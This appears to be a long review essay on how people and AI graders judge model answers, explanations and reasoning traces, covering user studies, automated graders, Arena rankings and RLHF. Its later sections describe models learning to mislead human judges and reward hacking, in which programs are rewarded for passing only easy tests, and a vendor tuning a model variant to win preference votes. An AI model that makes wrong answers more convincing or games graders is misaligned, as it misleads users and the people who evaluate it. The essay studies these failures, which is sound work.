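| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% | 58.3% |
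| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that they increase false trust. Their results for traces contradict this. People who saw the full trace accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, but many more right answers, so their overall accuracy rose and their false trust fell. False trust was highest when people had no explanation. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't tell whether a bare answer is right. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations were informative.

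The conclusion fits one-sided explanations slightly better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 4 points. But acceptance of right answers rose by almost 14 points.

Both the summary and the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone, although the researchers describe arguments for and against as the only format that did. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, but their overall accuracy was the same as with the full trace.

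All these comparisons are very uncertain, and the paper reports no significance tests. Each acceptance rate comes from 96 or 100 judgments. People who saw only the answer accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers, and people who saw arguments for and against accepted 45 of 96, a difference of seven judgments. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about plus or minus 14 points, and probably wider because each person contributed four of the judgments. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers, from traces and one-sided explanations, barely exceed what chance could explain. An experiment would need more than 700 judgments of wrong answers per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. The study also doesn't show that traces are harmless, because they might raise or lower acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without this experiment detecting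 it.

Measuring only overrating can make an explanation look harmful even when it improves discrimination between right and wrong answers. Half of the answers were right, but people who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of all the answers, and people who saw the trace accepted 64.5%. The trace therefore doubled overrating, from about 7 points to 14.5, even though it apparently made people better judges. This happened because people who saw only the answer wrongly rejected about 40% of the right answers, which offset many of the wrong answers they accepted. People who saw the trace rejected fewer right answers, so these rejections offset fewer of the wrong answers they accepted.

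How often the model fails still matters more than the format. If the model had succeeded only 20% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, roughly three quarters of the accepted answers in every group would have been wrong.

#### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how accurately they then judged the model, with false trust in parentheses.

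| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

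When shown only the answer, people who said they knew the solution judged it well, while everyone else did no better than guessing. Palod and colleagues report that arguments for and against help most when people aren't confident they can solve the problem. This was true of people who thought they might solve it with more time, but among those who couldn't solve it at all, the full trace did slightly better on both measures. These groups are even smaller than the main ones, so the exact order means little.

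#### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of full traces, even though R1 produced the traces on the way to its answers and a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People said whether the trace was helpful after giving their verdict, and someone who has just accepted an answer is likely to describe the explanation as helpful, so these figures don't establish that satisfying traces are the most misleading. With arguments for and against, people judged more answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful (64.0%)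 than when they didn't (50.9%).

The paper's worked example suggests a limit to arguments for and against an answer. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying any in the answer itself. A judge who can't do the integral wouldn't know whether these warnings apply.

### Sources, contradictions and expressions of doubt

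Some features of a reply, such as sources, can make people more sceptical of wrong answers in particular. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to answers without explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and increased agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. The links were all real and mostly led to accurate information, which isn't always the case in practice. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although people who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with. Sources are also better suited to factual questions than to mathematics, because if a problem leaves out a number, there may be no page that gives it.

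Contradictions in an explanation may also help people reject wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Some of this difference could be due to the three questions involved, since the researchers didn't add or remove contradictions themselves. In a later experiment with Theta, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), contradictory explanations made people less confident but had no reliable effect on their accuracy. The high rate of agreement even with contradictory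 explanations is a concern for faulty problems, where the reasoning may be consistent with an invented premise.

A third possibility is for the model to express doubt when its confidence is low. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their replies with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. People's confidence followed the wording closely. The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by analyzing only the existing judgments in which the two happened to match. Among these, people's discrimination score was 0.65–0.69, up from 0.59–0.60 with ordinary explanations. Their average calibration error for GPT-3.5 fell from 26 points to 15.

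The researchers chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. This probably exaggerates the benefit, though other cut-offs often helped too. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know what to answer instead. Doubt might be enough when a problem is faulty, because the user only needs to reject the answer. But this would work only if the model's confidence is low on faulty problems, which the experiment didn't test.

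### The closest cases to faulty problems

None of these experiments gave people a set of faulty problems to judge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied whether the model's reasoning was correct and how confident it sounded, but not whether the question was flawed.

The second half of the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues most closely resembles a problem with a missing premise. In the first half, people and the model both received ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the second half, people also received a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The model did not receive this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

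People sensibly relied on the model less once they had the extra information, but they adjusted less if they could see its reasoning. Agreement with the model fell by 11.5 points without reasoning, 8.7 with brief reasoning and 9.0 with extensive reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2, 16.2 and 15.0 points respectively. The accuracy gains may differ partly because reasoning had already helped people slightly in the first half, leaving less room to improve. The effect is small, but participants had the missing fact and knew that the model didn't. People who ask a question with a missing premise usually have neither advantage.

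Kim and colleagues also ran a preliminary study in which 16 people used ChatGPT freely and described their thoughts aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in nine of those. One task resembled a trick problem. Sue covers a Go board with rice, starting with a single grain and doubling the amount from each square to the next, and people had to work out how many grains the last square gets. The problem is similar to a famous one about a chessboard, which has 64 squares. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size for the Go board, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources.

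The researchers treated this problem as having a single correct answer, but it is arguably ambiguous too. A standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction, which form 324 squares, but players place their stones on the 361 points where the lines cross. The last square gets 2^323 grains if Sue uses the actual squares, or 2^360 if "square" means a place for a stone.

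## Experiments on whether judges find the flaw in the reasoning

A judge can read every step of a wrong solution and still miss the faulty one. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant an error in a piece of reasoning and ask people to look for one. People's success depends heavily on the kind of error, and they do worst when the error is an omission.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

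In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

GPT-4V, an older model, wrote the pieces of reasoning, and human annotators checked that they were sound. The researchers left some pieces unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. To create a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. To invent a detail, they added something plausible that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Half of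 the verdicts matched the label that came with the scenario, and half went against it.

The table shows how many people said that the reasoning contained an error.

| Planted error | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict went against the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

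Discrimination, again measured by Youden's J, is about 54 points for contradictions, 51 for invented details and only 24 for omissions.

Readers can check for a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and for an invented detail by comparing the text with the picture, but an omission leaves nothing in the text to compare. Readers are also used to filling gaps, because people routinely leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. Some participants may have noticed a missing step and not considered it an error.

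Omissions are the closest match to a missing premise, but a model may either leave the gap unmentioned or fill it with an invented detail. The usual derivation of 1/3 for the two-children puzzle never mentions how we learned that one child is a boy, so a judge would have to notice that this step is missing. If a model instead writes that Paco has seven pencils when the problem gives no number, a judge could catch the invention by rereading the question. These results suggest that judges will find unstated assumptions harder to catch than made-up numbers, though nobody in this experiment read a problem with a missing premise.

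#### Disagreement with the verdict

People flagged far more errors when the verdict went against the label, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Their discrimination between flawed and sound reasoning hardly changed. For contradictions it was 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it didn't, and for omissions it was 27 and 21. Each of these figures compares groups of only about 100 people, so small differences mean little.

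This doesn't fit well with selective scrutiny. If disliking the verdict had made people check more carefully, they should have become better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, but they seem mostly to have become more suspicious. But some of the apparent false alarms may be reasonable, since someone who rejects a verdict probably also rejects a step that led to it.

People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.12 among people who missed the error, 3.23 among those who read sound reasoning, and 1.99 among those who flagged the error.

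#### Confident wording

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "perhaps" or "clearly". People flagged errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust barely changed.

These three rates average about 46%, but people flagged about 58% of the flawed chains, so the tone figures must also include chains with sound reasoning. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording did hide some real errors.

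#### Limits of moral scenarios

There is no agreed list of premises that a moral argument needs, so whether a deleted sentence was essential is partly a matter of opinion. In mathematics, one can often prove that the remaining information doesn't determine an answer. That could make omissions easier to catch for a judge who thinks to check, but a judge who can't follow the algebra has less basis for judging than someone using ordinary moral intuitions on a moral question. Participants could also check the argument against facts in the picture, whereas most mathematics problems have no such source.

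*Critical or Compliant?* also argues that omissions are the most common error in real model output, because it found them in roughly 56–68% of explanations from six models. This estimate is shaky. The automated grader that produced it wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning chains in a separate test. In another check, the grader found errors of any kind in only 23% of explanations from GPT-5.2, one of the six models.

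### Locating the faulty step

People did much better in an experiment in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Fifty people recruited in university classes judged GPT-5's solutions to problems in school arithmetic, logic or factual question answering. Each problem had solutions in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning and a plan followed by its execution. The solutions averaged just under four steps.

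The researchers inserted either a wrong calculation or a false premise (a statement that contradicted the problem or an earlier step). Participants chose the step they thought was wrong, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell. In the table, "noticed" includes people who said they couldn't tell, and the last column shows which format people found most helpful overall.

| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step located | False alarms on sound reasoning | Votes |
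|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority answer | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Solution from a general template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

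Lim and colleagues report that, in cases where people named a step, people located 95.5% of the errors in plain reasoning and 57.1% in plan-based reasoning. Of all the planted errors, people located 88% and 50%, respectively.

The gap is probably too large to come from chance differences between participants, but it could easily come from the particular errors that were planted. Both formats had planted errors in only six problems, so a couple of awkwardly placed errors could account for much of the difference. A mistake in a plan may also reappear when the model carries out the plan, in which case two steps look wrong but only one counts as the right choice.

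The paper's broader conclusion, that people prefer formats that make them worse judges, has weaker support. The plan-based format won the overall vote by 13 to 11. Asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain reasoning and six chose the plan-based format, which matches how well they did. The difference in false alarms was also small, with five for the plan-based format and two for plain reasoning.

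People located the faulty step in 109 cases but chose the right description of the error in only 43 of them. This may be due as much to the descriptions as to people's understanding, since a false premise and a wrong calculation can be hard to tell apart when both lead to a wrong number.

### Why detection rates differ so much

Across all six formats, Lim and colleagues' participants noticed 163 of 173 planted errors (94%) and raised false alarms on 14% of sound solutions. The false alarm rate for the moral scenarios was almost the same, at 15.5%. The higher detection rate therefore comes from a better ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, rather than a greater readiness to see errors.

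Both experiments asked people directly whether there was an error, so the instructions explain less of this than one might expect. The students also had to name a step, which may have encouraged them to go through the solution line by line.

The kind of error probably matters more. Lim and colleagues planted errors that resembled the contradictions and invented details that people caught fairly easily in the moral scenarios. They planted no omissions, although participants could choose "missing reasoning step" as a description of the error.

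Repetition also helped participants notice errors, because each of them saw the same problem solved in all six formats, usually with errors in only some. Someone who had just read that a total was 40 would easily notice a solution that gave 45. A user who asks a model a question once has no second answer to compare, although they could get one by asking again.

The problems were also easier to check than moral arguments, and the solutions were short. Neither experiment tested traces of several thousand words, which reasoning models can produce. The 94% is best read as how well people can do when the reasoning is checkable and only a few lines long, and the mistake is visible.

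### Right answers with flawed reasoning

One study did give people some problems with a missing premise. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer. They call the result VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It has 1,001 solutions with four kinds of flaw:

- A missing premise: the researchers deleted a necessary fact from the question, so the solution uses a fact that appears from nowhere.
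- A missing step: they deleted an essential step from the solution.
- Shuffled steps: they put the steps in random order.
- Circular reasoning: a model wrote a solution that asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

In one experiment, 195 American adults each solved three schoolbook problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. Grades ran from 0 to 3, and only a 3 meant the solution had no flaws.

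People solved 80.8% of the problems. They gave full marks to 83.1% of sound solutions, 19.7% of solutions with wrong answers and 25.5% of solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. They therefore graded 74.5% of this last group correctly, about six points below their solving accuracy.

That six-point gap is less informative than the acceptance rates, because guessing raises scores much more in grading than in solving. A correct answer did not mislead people much: they were only about six points more likely to accept bad reasoning when it led to a right answer than when it led to a wrong one. They accepted sound reasoning about 58 points more often than flawed reasoning, compared with 21 points for people given full traces on difficult entrance exam problems. The obvious difference is that the people in this experiment could solve most of the problems themselves.

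Omissions were again the exception, with people doing little better than chance at noticing a missing step. If the four kinds of flaw were equally common in the human experiment, people must have caught about 83% of the other three kinds on average. Missing premises are one of those three kinds, which seems encouraging.

However, the instructions had prepared people for this case. Under the grading guide, a student who made up premises got a 0, and the guide gave an example in which the question was only "How many students are catching up on homework?" Another example gave full marks for replying that this question was unsolvable. The guide had no example of a missing step. People who have just been shown an unsolvable question may catch many more of them than ordinary users would. The result shows that people who know enough mathematics can notice a missing premise, but not how often they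 do so unprompted.

Some of the missing steps were also trivial. In one problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then 25 miles as the distance between stops, without writing 40 − 15 = 25. This counts as a flaw under the grading guide, but many teachers would accept it. A judge who misses such an obvious subtraction makes a much smaller mistake than one who doesn't notice that the problem never gave a needed fact.

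### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

In the experiments so far, judges decided whether the written reasoning holds up. But a trace doesn't necessarily show how the model arrived at its answer, although users often conclude that it does. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, including the question, using internal calculations that the trace doesn't record. The trace can repeat a fact that the model would have used anyway, and a phrase that seems to carry no information can influence the model.

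Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They used 30 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on schoolbook mathematics. For each pair of sentences tested, they deleted only the earlier one and had the model generate the later one again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the earlier one had influenced it. They switched off the randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could have caused a change.

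Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read a trace up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced that sentence. They also saw what the model would have written without the influential sentence.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a technical background. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time.

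The paper's example shows why this was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the trace includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would have started a different one about what to find first. A reader would naturally pick another earlier sentence, which restates the problem and includes the length of each sprint. Deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the question.

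The test doesn't measure whether deleting a sentence changes the model's method or answer. In this example, deleting the filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but perhaps neither of those. The later sentence is still true because of the restated fact, so participants who chose that fact had misunderstood how the model generated its text, but not the mathematics. Participants' accuracy also varied with the model, from 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. Levy and colleagues show that people can't reliably tell from reading a trace how each sentence influenced later ones, but not that traces are useless as evidence.

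People judging an answer should treat the trace as an argument and check whether it supports the conclusion. A sentence such as "all the necessary information is given" is not evidence that the model checked. It is still unclear how closely traces follow the underlying computation, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled.

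### Automated graders and right answers

Developers often use models as judges because they are cheap and can solve the problems themselves. But being able to solve a problem can make a model worse at judging solutions to it. Sun and colleagues gave their grading task to nine reasoning models, with the same guide and examples that people received. The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems and gave full marks to no more than 2.6% of solutions with wrong answers. They were much more lenient towards flawed reasoning that ended in a right answer.

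| Judge | Full marks for flawed reasoning with a right answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| People | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| o1 | 74.8% |

The weakest results come from older models, and the two best models did better than people. Those two models also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions, compared with 83.1% for people, so they didn't do better just by being stricter. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because they graded all 1,001 solutions, including some to harder competition problems, while people graded only solutions to schoolbook problems. The paper's general claim that people judge reasoning more robustly than models doesn't hold for the best models it tested.

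#### Checking the answer instead of the steps

Sun and colleagues suggest that models often solve the problem themselves, see that their answer matches the one given, and then excuse or overlook flaws in the steps. This resembles belief bias in people, with the model's own solution in place of a prior belief.

In one problem from the study, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution says he has 20 trucks, citing a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation that wasn't there. The grade was generous but not absurd, since the solution points out that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60.

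More direct evidence comes from four smaller models with publicly available weights. The researchers took flawed solutions that these models had approved and increased the final answer by one without changing the reasoning. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. Changing only the model's internal representation of the answer had a similar effect. So the right answer clearly contributed to the approvals, but the models may have rejected some solutions because the change added a new error, such as stating 21 after the reasoning reaches 20.

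Training a model to grade individual steps doesn't necessarily solve this. Sun and colleagues also tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One caught 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers, and only 49% of those with a missing step. This is possibly because developers often label training steps automatically, by having a model continue from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap and still reach the right answer, so the faulty step gets a good label.

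#### Asking about missing premises

Automated graders also struggle with omissions in moral reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, six models that can process images caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Asking repeatedly didn't help much. Over five attempts, a grader found only 42% of the omissions at least once.

The grader's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked only whether there was an error, the grader caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains. Defining the three kinds of error raised detection of omissions to 79% with no more false alarms. Telling the grader specifically to check for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Discrimination, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, therefore rose from 11 points to 59 with the definitions, then fell to 40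 with the specific instruction.

### Automated graders and the answer key

Most of the flaws in VAIR are in solutions that reach the correct answer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) covers the more familiar problem of wrong answers that seem right. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had given to school and textbook physics questions. Their marks were compared with a human reference, usually the majority view of three markers.

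All five models gave full marks to 13 answers whose human reference mark was zero. When the models were also given the correct solution, only two of the 13 still got full marks from all five. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models had not checked the calculations and had accepted numbers that looked plausible and had suitable units. The models had to give a mark without first writing out any reasoning, which may have made this more likely.

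But both examples in the paper depend on an unstated assumption. One asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28.0 by 8.5 metres and 1.8 metres deep. GPT-3.5 gave about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The textbook's answer is 28 million, which includes the force from the air above the water. The word "total" fits the textbook's answer better, but a reader could fairly read the question as being about the water alone.

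In the other example, a man eats 3,000 kilocalories and loses half of that energy by evaporating water, and the question is how much water evaporates. The textbook's answer, 2.59 kg, fits the heat needed to evaporate water at body temperature. GPT-3.5's answer, 2.76 kg, is close to the result for water at boiling point. The question, as paraphrased in the paper, mentions no temperature. The textbook's assumption is more sensible for a person, but both examples are disagreements about what to assume as much as failures of arithmetic. At least some of the 13 may therefore be ambiguous questions for which the answer key assumed only one reading.

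The correct solution helped mainly by giving the models a number to compare against. It helped less when an answer was right but looked different from the solution's. Without a solution, all five models scored nine answers at zero that people had given full marks. With a solution, the number of such answers rose to 12. In one such case, the textbook's answer was 9.4 yards and GPT-3.5 had given the more precise 9.361.

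Yeadon and colleagues then supplied deliberately corrupted solutions, for instance with the main number doubled or a sign flipped. On answers that people had given full marks, the models' average error rose from about 4–12% of the available marks to 29–60%. In five of these cases, each worth several marks, every model gave zero to a correct answer.

An automated grader with an answer key mostly checks whether an answer matches the key. That works well when the question has one answer and the key is right. But if the question lacks a premise and the key still lists the original answer, a model that guesses the missing number can get full marks, while one that points out the flaw may get none.

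## What happens when human approval becomes the score

Outside experiments, websites turn people's verdicts into public rankings of models, and developers train new models on those verdicts. A mistake that many judges share can then influence which models people choose and how new models learn to answer.

### From votes to rankings

The best-known ranking comes from Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later called LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

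Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength S and picks the strengths that best predict the votes:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(S_B − S_A)).

Voters' mistakes don't necessarily spoil such a ranking. Suppose one answer is right and the other is wrong. The voter judges each separately, votes for the one they accept, and picks at random if they accept both or neither. The right answer then wins with probability (1 + J)/2, where J is again the rate of accepting right answers minus the rate of accepting wrong ones. A voter with J = 0.3 picks the right answer 65% of the time, which is enough to put the more accurate model first over thousands of votes.

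Human approval can rank models in the wrong order if one model's wrong answers are more convincing than another's. In an invented example, model A is right 60% of the time and model B 50%, and judges accept 90% of right answers from either. If they accept 30% of A's wrong answers but 60% of B's, they approve of A 66% of the time and B 75% of the time. The worse model then ranks first, and more votes make that order look more certain without correcting it.

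### Adjusting for length and formatting

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate how an answer looks from what it contains. Their method, style control, adds terms to the formula for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The length term uses

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

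A difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) gives z = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but z = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression jointly estimates each model's strength and how much z shifts the vote.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. Arena later added controls for emoji and tone, and its *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

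These results come from ordinary votes, so they don't show what would happen if someone lengthened an answer without changing its content. A long answer may win because it explains more, in which case style control penalises it unfairly. Style control also leaves the vote unchanged when two answers have the same length, formatting and tone, even if one rests on an invented premise.

### The Llama 4 episode

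In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. That score put Maverick just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the Maverick in the Arena was not the version Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests and, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

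The customised version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoji. With style control it fell from second place to fifth, while the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from tone, other features that voters liked, or better answers. The gap in rank also looks larger than the gap in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores.

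Meta had also tested 27 private variants in the Arena before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Picking the best of many scores inflates the winner's score even without any tuning. If 27 equally good variants each have a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

The Decoder reported that LMArena rejected the paper's conclusions and called such testing a legitimate way to find the variant people like best. It is legitimate for that purpose, but the winning variant then needs new votes to get a fair score. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 the site started labelling the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it gets enough new votes.

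### Whether voters choose correct answers

According to its *FAQ*, Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model, extended with style control. It now also gives less weight to pairs of models that meet often and removes votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026 it began correcting for two biases in a new kind of contest that interrupts ordinary chats. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. None of these corrections depends on whether the winning answer was right.

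Most prompts on such sites have no answer key, so direct evidence about correctness is scarce. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined a sample of 50 and found that only 12 responses made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained an error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. These two cases show that users sometimes prefer the least accurate option, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often.

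Other checks compare voters with experts. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, reviewed 133 votes and judged 9% incorrect and another 17% debatable. *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, found that experts agreed with users on 68% of votes other than ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement with an expert's preference doesn't measure accuracy, because a voter and an expert can agree when both miss the same fault. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed site, also distinguishes preference from accuracy.

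Arena also launched a ranking of agents in June 2026 that uses signs such as retries and users' disapproval, and in October it added an index that tracks failures such as "deceptive completion".

### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence about which mistakes an overall rating misses. One group of paid raters marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly model outputs, and a different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting or changing information in the request lowered it much less.

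That ordering is worrying for problems with a missing premise. A model that invents the missing number changes the request, which lowers its score only a little, while a model that declines to answer may seem to be refusing. But the raters never faced this choice, because the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts.

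Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Raters may have rewarded assertive wording, or good answers may have sounded more assured. If raters did reward the wording, even in part, training a model on such scores will make it more assertive whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### How training on human feedback works

A model that has only learned to continue ordinary text is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model that, when prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush and then rambles on about the governor of Florida. Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

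1. People rate the model's answers or choose between pairs of them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts. With pairs, they can use the Bradley–Terry formula again, this time to score individual answers.
3. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

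The reward model replaces the raters in the third step because having people read every answer would be impractical. It learns to predict what people approve of, including what they approve of by mistake.

Under the formula for perceived success, (1 − m)a + f(1 − a), training can raise approval by making the model right more often (raising a) or by making its wrong answers more convincing (raising f). One extra point of accuracy adds J points of approval, and one extra point of false acceptance adds 1 − a points. For a judge with J = 0.3 and a model that is right 80% of the time, the extra point of accuracy adds more approval, 0.3 points compared with 0.2. If the model is right only 20% of the time, as it might be on faulty problems, the extra point of false acceptance adds more, 0.8 points compared with 0.3. Whether training increases accuracy or false acceptance also depends on which is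 easier to learn.

### An experiment on training and false acceptance

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens by comparing two models before and after RLHF. Each model had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five paid readers, who could see the passage, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

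The other model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for it, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated student programmers in a pilot study, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

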